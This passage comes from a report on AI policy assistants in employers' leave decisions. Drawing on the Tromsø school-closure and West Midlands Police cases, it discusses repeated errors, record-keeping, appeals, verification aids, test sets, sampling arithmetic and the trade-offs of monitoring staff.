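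In February 2025, the Norwegian municipality of Tromsø proposed closing eight schools. University staff noticed they couldn't find some of the research the proposal cited. A newspaper could trace only 7 of the 18 sources listed, according to Utdanningsnytt's *The school scandal in Tromsø* (2025). A professor said the municipality had quoted him on something he had never written. The municipality's chief executive, Stig Tore Johnsen, said people had written the document but had used AI as an aid.

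The municipality withdrew its report. Its director of education left her post, saying that a leader has to take responsibility for errors in her area (digi.no, *Kommunetopp må gå av etter KI-skandale i Tromsø*). Johnsen also left later that year. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, he publicly accepted responsibility, although nothing indicates that he used the AI himself. *Skolen min* ("My school"), the local newspaper iTromsø's account of its own investigation (Giske, Skog and colleagues, 2026), connects his departure with the AI scandal, but the articles it lists also link his departure to a procurement scandal and to complaints from whistleblowers.

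The consultancy PwC investigated and found that the municipality had no systems for responsible use of AI, no training and nobody in charge of it. According to an iTromsø headline, someone had warned of errors in the sources two months before the report came out.

In both cases the blame went well beyond the nearest person, which one wouldn't expect from Elish's idea. In Tromsø this was partly because the journalists chose to focus on failures of the system rather than on the project leader who had delivered the report. Both cases also had national press coverage and outside investigators. A single employee who is refused leave has neither, and whoever handles the complaint may look no further than the officer.

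The police employee used Copilot to search for information, and the project leader in Tromsø used ChatGPT to produce text. Unlike a policy assistant, neither tool was limited to a fixed set of approved documents, a limit that means software can block invented sources. Because these differences affect which errors are likely, the two cases are weak evidence of how often policy assistants go wrong.

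iTromsø's own research tool was closer to a policy assistant. It used RAG with a reranker to search thousands of pages of municipal documents, and journalists could check its answers against the sources it cited. Giske and colleagues credit it with leads for several stories but give no error rate.

Outsiders could expose the invented sources because football results and academic publications are public. An employer's circulars usually aren't, so an employee outside the HR department may have no way to find out that the assistant missed one.

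### Forty refusals that agree with one another

Suppose an employer decides 1,000 leave cases a year. In 4% of them, the outcome depends on whether the circular's lower threshold applies. If the assistant cites only section 4.2 every time and officers adopt its answer, the number of wrong refusals is:

$$1{,}000 \times 0.04 = 40$$

All 40 refusals cite the same genuine section and give the same reason. The error rate is 100% for employees whose claim depends on the circular, although it is only 4% overall.

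Colleagues make mistakes in a different pattern. Suppose officers ask various colleagues instead, and each colleague independently has a one-in-five chance of getting this question wrong. About 8 of the 40 decisions will then be wrong, and rarely more than 13. An assistant that has a one-in-five chance of misreading a rule, and then repeats its reading in every case, also makes 8 errors on average. But it makes either 40 or none:

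$$0.2 \times 40 + 0.8 \times 0 = 8$$

A reviewer can notice the colleagues' errors by comparing files, because 32 employees got their leave and 8 with the same length of service didn't. The assistant's 40 refusals are consistent with each other, so they look like the work of a well-trained team to a reviewer who checks them against section 4.2. Consistency is normally a sign of good casework, but here it makes the error harder to see.

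The figure of 40 holds only if every officer gets the same answer and follows it. In practice, answers vary with the wording of the question, and some officers will know about the circular. In the trial with benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles, caseworkers who were shown a wrong suggestion still answered correctly 18.5% of the time. At that rate, about 33 of the 40 refusals would remain. There seems to be no published study of how often a policy assistant repeats one error across real cases.

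People can also spread a single mistake widely. A wrong slide in a training course or a faulty letter template could produce the same 40 refusals. At West Midlands Police, inaccurate claims passed from the letter of 10 October into the report of 24 October, and an officer told Cooke's team that the force had based its main media messages on the report. Readers may take each copy of a claim for a separate source.

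The employer can correct a repeated error in one place. Adding the circular to the document set could fix every later answer, whereas each colleague who misunderstands a rule has to learn it separately. The employer can also find the 40 employees and pay them what it owes, if it has kept a record of who received the wrong answer.

### What the employer has to keep

To reconstruct the refusal later, the employer needs seven things:

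- **The question.** It shows whether the officer gave the date of birth.
- **The answer, in full.** Asking again may produce a different one.
- **The passages that the search retrieved.** They show what the model had in front of it.
- **The versions of the documents.** Someone may since have amended section 4.2 or uploaded the circular.
- **The version of the model and the date.** A name isn't enough, because a model's behaviour can change under the same name, as Simpson and colleagues found.
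- **Whether the officer opened the source.** If she didn't, she needs some other explanation for how she knew the rule.
- **The officer's own reasons.** She has to write them at the time, before she knows that anyone will question the decision.

With these, an investigator can locate the fault instead of assuming that it lies with the person who signed:

| What the record shows | What went wrong | Who can fix it |
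|---|---|---|
| The circular wasn't in the document set that day | Nobody had uploaded it | The manual's owner and the team that runs the assistant |
| It was in the set, but the search didn't retrieve it | The search missed the amendment | The team, perhaps with the supplier |
| The model received it, but the answer ignored it | The model misapplied the rules | The supplier, or the team by changing the model or its instructions |
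| The answer mentioned it, and the officer refused anyway | She overlooked it or misunderstood it | The officer and her manager |

Without the record, all four cases look the same, because each leaves a signed refusal that cites section 4.2.

In the police case, missing records kept Cooke from establishing exactly what the Dutch police had said. The force's information about Amsterdam came partly from a video meeting with Dutch commanders, which nobody recorded. The British officer who attended turned his handwritten notes into an email and then disposed of the notes.

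The use of Copilot was unauthorised, and the people who knew about it didn't tell the chief constable at first. He told MPs in December 2025 that the invented match hadn't come from an AI search, and in January that the force didn't use AI. Days later he had to correct this in writing. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he hadn't misled it on purpose but criticised him for not finding out.

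In Tromsø the chat logs survived, and journalists spent months trying to get them. The municipality refused to release them, arguing that they weren't documents. The newspaper iTromsø then discovered that the municipality had already sent them to PwC. The state's regional supervisory authority finally ruled that chat logs come under Norway's freedom of information law.

The several hundred pages of logs showed that the project leader had told ChatGPT not to quality-check the text and sources. Until then, iTromsø had relied on an AI detector it had built, which could only establish that passages resembled AI-generated text. According to Giske and colleagues, the logs confirmed much of what the detector had flagged, but only the logs showed what the project leader had asked for.

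Questions about leave can contain details of an employee's health or family, so a log of them is another sensitive file to protect. Recording which links an officer opens is also a form of surveillance, and she may respond by clicking every link without reading anything. An employer could reduce both problems by keeping the full record only when an answer contributes to a decision about someone, and deleting it once the time for appeals and legal claims has passed.

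The record also has to be linked to the case. The assistant's log and the employee's file are usually in different systems. Without a shared case number, an investigator would have to match them by date and guesswork. If officers use a general chatbot on their own phones, the employer has no log.

### When the letter cites only the manual

Suppose the refusal letter states that section 4.2 requires 12 months' service and that the employee has completed 7. The employee appeals. The appeal panel finds the 12-month rule in section 4.2 and counts 7 months of service. It finds no error in the letter and rejects the appeal.

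The letter doesn't indicate that software chose section 4.2. The panel assumes that an officer who knows the manual selected the rule, so it has no reason to ask what else the search retrieved. The employee can't ask either, because nobody has told them about the assistant.

If a panel member happens to know the circular, this employee wins the appeal. But the panel will probably attribute the refusal to one officer's oversight and perhaps recommend more training for her. The other 39 employees don't hear about it, and the assistant gives the next officer the same answer.

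Asylum applicants in the UK face a similar problem with higher stakes, because the Home Office doesn't tell them when it uses AI in their cases. A refusal can cite a country note without showing that a search tool selected and summarised it. Even the official may not see where an answer came from. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that one caseworker in the pilot received answers without source references and had to do extra work to verify them.

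An appeal body that reviews all the rules and evidence afresh can still reach the right result without knowing about the assistant, and that may be all that matters to the person appealing. But the body has to find the missing rule itself, and it can't tell the employer that the error probably affects other people.

A note in the file would be more useful if it recorded when the assistant's answer supplied the reading of the rule or the reasons for the decision, and referred to the stored record. The panel could then check why the circular was missing, and the employer could search the log for the other 39 refusals. Mentioning AI in every letter wouldn't help much, because the sentence would soon become boilerplate and would also appear where an officer had only looked up a section number.

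## Which safeguards help people catch errors?

A quotation shown beside an answer can help people spot a misquoted threshold, but not a circular that the search missed. So a safeguard has to suit the error it is meant to catch, whether officers use it to check answers themselves or supervisors use it for oversight.

The simplest safeguard, a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes, seems to do little. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed studies of how people use AI advice, few of which involved an organisation's own assistant. In one study, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" made no difference to how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, people caught more errors when they knew where the system tended to fail. A specific warning, such as "this answer may miss recent circulars", might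 therefore work better for a policy assistant. Blanchard and colleagues also found that few studies record whether people checked an answer, though most record whether they accepted it.

### Quotations and links to the exact place

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), Irons, Cooper and colleagues asked 162 Americans to judge AI answers about articles on threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third group read another AI's explanation of the answer. The last column below is estimated from the other results, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers in each group were wrong.

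| Support | Seconds per correct judgment | Correct judgments | Answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | About 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | About 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | About 41% |

Reading the paragraphs saved people more than a quarter of the time without a significant loss of accuracy. People who read the explanations were faster still, but they accepted most of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy looks respectable only because most answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. The researchers had told the explaining AI to justify each answer, so a more neutral explanation might do less harm. Still, an employer would do better to show staff the manual's own text than a second AI's explanation.

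People with the full text were the most accurate on answers that drew on several parts of an article, although their lead over the paragraph group wasn't significant. The parental-leave question needs this kind of answer. Irons and colleagues excluded people who rarely opened the supporting material, so their results show how well people check with each kind of support, but not how many would check at work.

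Showing evidence in its original place also seems to help. *PageGuide* (2026) tested a browser extension that does this on web pages. Across 92 users, accuracy rose from 65% to 77% and the average time fell from 73 to 67 seconds. In *HANSEL* (2026), people checking the answers of web-browsing AI agents reached correct verdicts faster and visited fewer pages when they had interactive evidence, which is an improvement only if the evidence is complete.

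Highlighting can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to maths and reading questions. Those who saw the supporting facts highlighted took nearly 25% less time but were more likely to accept both right and wrong answers.

Quotations take little effort to add, and software can confirm that they are genuine, as in Bloomberg's EvidenT. Zhang and colleagues found that most models supported their claims better when the prompt explicitly required quotations for every point.

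### Exceptions, dates and referrals

The assistant could help the officer catch the missing circular by showing a note beside section 4.2: "Amended for births from 1 April 2026. See also section 4.7 on breaks in service." No experiment seems to have tested such notes with staff, but they resemble the specific warnings that worked in Blanchard and colleagues' review.

Ju and Lee's results show that software for following cross-references isn't reliable enough to write these notes. The manual's owner could write them in a few minutes when issuing a circular. If nobody has checked a section for amendments, the display should state that, because officers may take an empty field to mean there are none.

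If the documents conflict or don't cover the question, the assistant should refer the officer to a policy specialist. If only a fact is missing, such as a date of birth, the assistant should ask the officer for it. Models often fail to detect gaps, so the employer could add fixed rules, such as sending every question about agency workers to a specialist.

Referrals can take up a lot of specialists' time. If 40 officers each ask 20 questions a day and the assistant refers 10% of them, specialists receive 80 questions a day. At 10 minutes each, that is more than 13 hours of work. Officers who have to wait until the next day for an answer may ask a general chatbot instead. Specialists can reduce the load by adding their answers to the document set, as long as someone keeps those up to date too.

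### Making the officer stop before deciding

An employer could set its leave system to record a refusal only after the officer has opened the source or written her own reasons. Researchers call such interruptions cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested related prompts on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts. Three of the five tasks contained an error. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth had no prompt.

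People prompted to identify assumptions accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts than people prompted to consider changes. But no prompted group did significantly better than the group without a prompt, so the abstract's claim that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance" is too strong.

An adjusted analysis seems to show the opposite, with the assumptions prompt reducing the odds of accurate feedback by more than half. It also reverses the full order of the four groups and the finding that people did worse on tasks with errors. The researchers may have coded accurate answers as inaccurate in this analysis, in which case the prompt did help. Until they clarify this, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

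Participants rated the combination of both exercises most helpful, but it didn't produce the best results. An employer therefore shouldn't choose a prompt just because staff like it.

Another option is to show the evidence before the answer. *VArify* (2026) tested this in a small study of a food science assistant. One participant inspected the evidence first, as intended, but another found the order confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the button that revealed the answer. The study was too short to show whether people would eventually click through to the answer without looking at the evidence.

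Hospitals have much more experience with interruptions, because their ordering software warns doctors about risky or duplicate orders. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported better prescribing. But in one study, a near-total block on ordering two drugs together delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately.

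Doctors also learn to ignore warnings. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an intensive care unit where doctors often overrode alerts about duplicate orders, sometimes without reading them. The likely causes were poor design and many false alarms. At another hospital, doctors had to phone the laboratory to override an alert and repeat certain tests, and they did so for only 3% of alerts. The hospital estimated that it avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, but it didn't count the doctors' time.

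Giving a reason can be more than a formality. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode more than half of the alerts about blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons, such as wanting to repeat the measurement, suggest that they had read the alert. But the doctors chose these reasons from a list, whereas a leave officer who has to write her own could paste in the assistant's explanation.

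These alerts respond to a specific danger, whereas a compulsory prompt after every leave question would mostly interrupt officers needlessly. If 5% of answers are wrong, 19 out of 20 prompts would follow a correct answer. It makes more sense to prompt officers only for refusals and disciplinary decisions, and to have them state the provisions and dates they applied. Briefly delaying a refusal also usually does less harm than delaying an emergency payment. Any block still needs an override for urgent cases, and someone should review each use of it afterwards.

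### Document owners and expert test questions

Outdated documents are easier to deal with before the officer asks her question. Every document needs a named owner who updates it and removes superseded versions from ordinary searches. The old rules, clearly dated, still have to be available for questions about past events. This takes staff time but prevents the same error from recurring across many cases.

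Policy experts should also write a test set, with the right answer and the governing provisions for each question. The most useful questions are often pairs that differ in one fact, such as a birth on 31 March or 1 April 2026, or a break of 30 or 31 days. Some questions should have no answer in the documents. The set also needs enough ordinary questions to show whether the assistant declines too often.

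Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, suggests testing an early-stage system on at least 100 examples, and more where the risk is higher. Commey's experiment shows why even a small change calls for retesting. Adding general rules to the prompt lowered one small model's score on document questions from 26 out of 30 to 9, but raised its score on extracting data in a fixed format from 4 out of 30 to 22. Anyone who tested only the extraction task would have seen a big improvement and missed the drop on document questions.

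These tests were small and partly generated from templates. They checked for citation marks and expected words, but not whether the sources supported the claims. An employer's experts would have to check that as well.

The employer should run the whole set of test questions after any change to the model, the prompt or the search settings, and after document changes that could affect the answers. It should also retest on a schedule, because a supplier can change a model without announcing it. Keeping some questions secret from the team that adjusts the assistant makes it harder to tune the assistant to the test.

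### How many answers and decisions to sample

A test set shows which questions the assistant gets wrong, but not how often staff ask them. For that, the employer needs a random sample of real answers. If a share *p* of all answers is wrong, the probability of drawing 300 answers without an error is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

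$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

If reviewers check 300 randomly sampled answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For a sample of *n* answers with no errors, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*. If they find one error in the 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every error. If they catch only half, a sample in which they find no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 2%. Reviewers who check only the cited section would miss every case that depends on the circular, however many answers they sampled.

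A sample with no errors is also weak evidence about rare questions. If adoption leave accounts for 2% of questions, a sample of 300 contains about six of them. Six correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for adoption leave. A repeated error that affects one answer in 500 has a 55% chance of not appearing in the sample.

The employer should take extra samples where errors are more likely or more harmful, such as refusals and cases decided soon after an amendment. If 60 randomly chosen refusals contain no errors, the employer can estimate that the error rate for refusals is below about 5%.

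The audit has to sample finished decisions as well as answers, because an officer can misapply a correct answer or fix a wrong one. The reviewer should decide each case from the rules and the employee's record before seeing what the assistant wrote. At 20 minutes each, 300 cases would take 100 hours, so a small employer may have to review fewer and accept a less precise estimate of the error rate.

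### Signs that staff have stopped reading the rules

An employer that introduced an assistant for looking up rules needs to notice when staff start basing decisions on its answers. One sign is that they open the cited sources less often. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) used logs to record whether people followed links or searched elsewhere, how long they took and whether they accepted the answer, and an employer could collect similar data. The rate at which staff open sources is weak evidence at any one time, but a fall from 40% to 10% within a few months would be worth investigating.

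Finding the assistant's wording in a decision letter is more direct evidence that staff relied on its answer. Software could remove standard phrases and quotations from the manual, then look for runs of words that the letter shares with the answer. Reviewers could start with the files that have the most overlap.

This kind of copying is possible because the assistant writes new text. According to EIN, the barristers' opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools says that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". Norris told Parliament that the department was also working on an asylum letter-writing assistant. If a tool like that used summaries from a policy search, the policy assistant's wording could end up in a letter without anyone pasting it.

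An agreement rate that matches the assistant's accuracy can hide both wrong answers that people accepted and right ones they rejected. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people with the full article accepted 71.5% of the answers, close to the 70% that were right. But by the estimate used in the table, they accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers and rejected about 9% of the right ones. If tests show that the assistant makes mistakes, an agreement rate close to 100% is a clearer warning that people are accepting wrong answers.

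Planted test questions are the most direct way to measure how often officers catch the assistant's errors. The employer gives officers fictional cases in which it knows the assistant's answer is wrong, and counts how many they catch. The cases must be fictional so that no real employee is refused leave because of a test. If officers catch 10 out of 40, the true catch rate is probably between 14% and 40%. This estimate is precise enough to show that a team has a problem, but not to rank its members.

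More detailed monitoring is possible. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) logged how 77 people recruited from two universities worked with a chatbot that gave some false information. Those who adopted more of the false information tended to copy and paste a lot, skip reading the task at the start and return repeatedly to the chatbot's answers. Those who adopted less read the task carefully and often edited what they pasted. These correlations come from short exercises, so the same habits may mean something different in an HR office.

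### The objection to watching staff

To find these patterns, Liu and colleagues recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and every pause of at least three seconds. Their participants had consented and received $25 for about an hour and a half. An employee can't refuse as easily, and a manager could use the same data to discipline people who read slowly. Officers might also open links only to have the clicks recorded, or stop asking questions that make them look ignorant. The monitoring would then make the data less reliable and the work worse.

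But if the employer monitors nothing, employees who are wrongly refused leave bear the cost of errors that nobody notices. Comparing letters with answers and using fictional cases provide much of the necessary information without recording anyone's screen. If the employer also needs figures on opened links, it could:

- report them only for teams, and not for very small ones
- delete the individual logs after a few weeks, except for records attached to a decision
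- keep them out of performance reviews
- agree the rules with staff representatives before monitoring starts
- tell staff that fictional cases exist, without revealing which ones they are

### Stricter checks for more serious consequences

Employers can keep more of the time a policy assistant saves if they match their safeguards to the harm an error could do. The scheme below is this report's own synthesis. It isn't an established standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

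| Use of the answer | Example | What the officer does | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine query | Finding the form for a desk move | Uses the answer, with a quotation and link available | Corrects reported errors and runs the test set |
| Step that is easy to reverse | Booking a training day | Opens the cited section | Includes these answers in the random sample |
| Approval of money or a benefit | Granting paid parental leave | Reads the rule, its exceptions and any amendments | Samples approvals for mistakes |
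| Refusal or other decision that affects someone's rights | Refusing leave or disciplining an employee | Makes the same full check, writes her own reasons and refers unclear cases to a specialist | Takes a larger sample for independent review and keeps the full record |

These are minimum checks, and some uses also carry legal duties. An approval can be harmful too, for example if the employer later demands the money back.

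In the earlier invented example, fully checking all 20 of a day's answers cut the officer's saving from 140 minutes to 20. If instead 12 of her questions are routine and need no check, 6 need a two-minute look at the cited section, and 2 need a six-minute full check, the checks take 24 minutes. She then saves 116 minutes, minus the time she spends writing reasons.

The assistant can't always determine from a question which row of the table applies. An officer may ask a general question about parental leave and later use the answer to refuse an application. The leave system should therefore apply the stricter requirements when she enters a refusal, whatever she asked the assistant.
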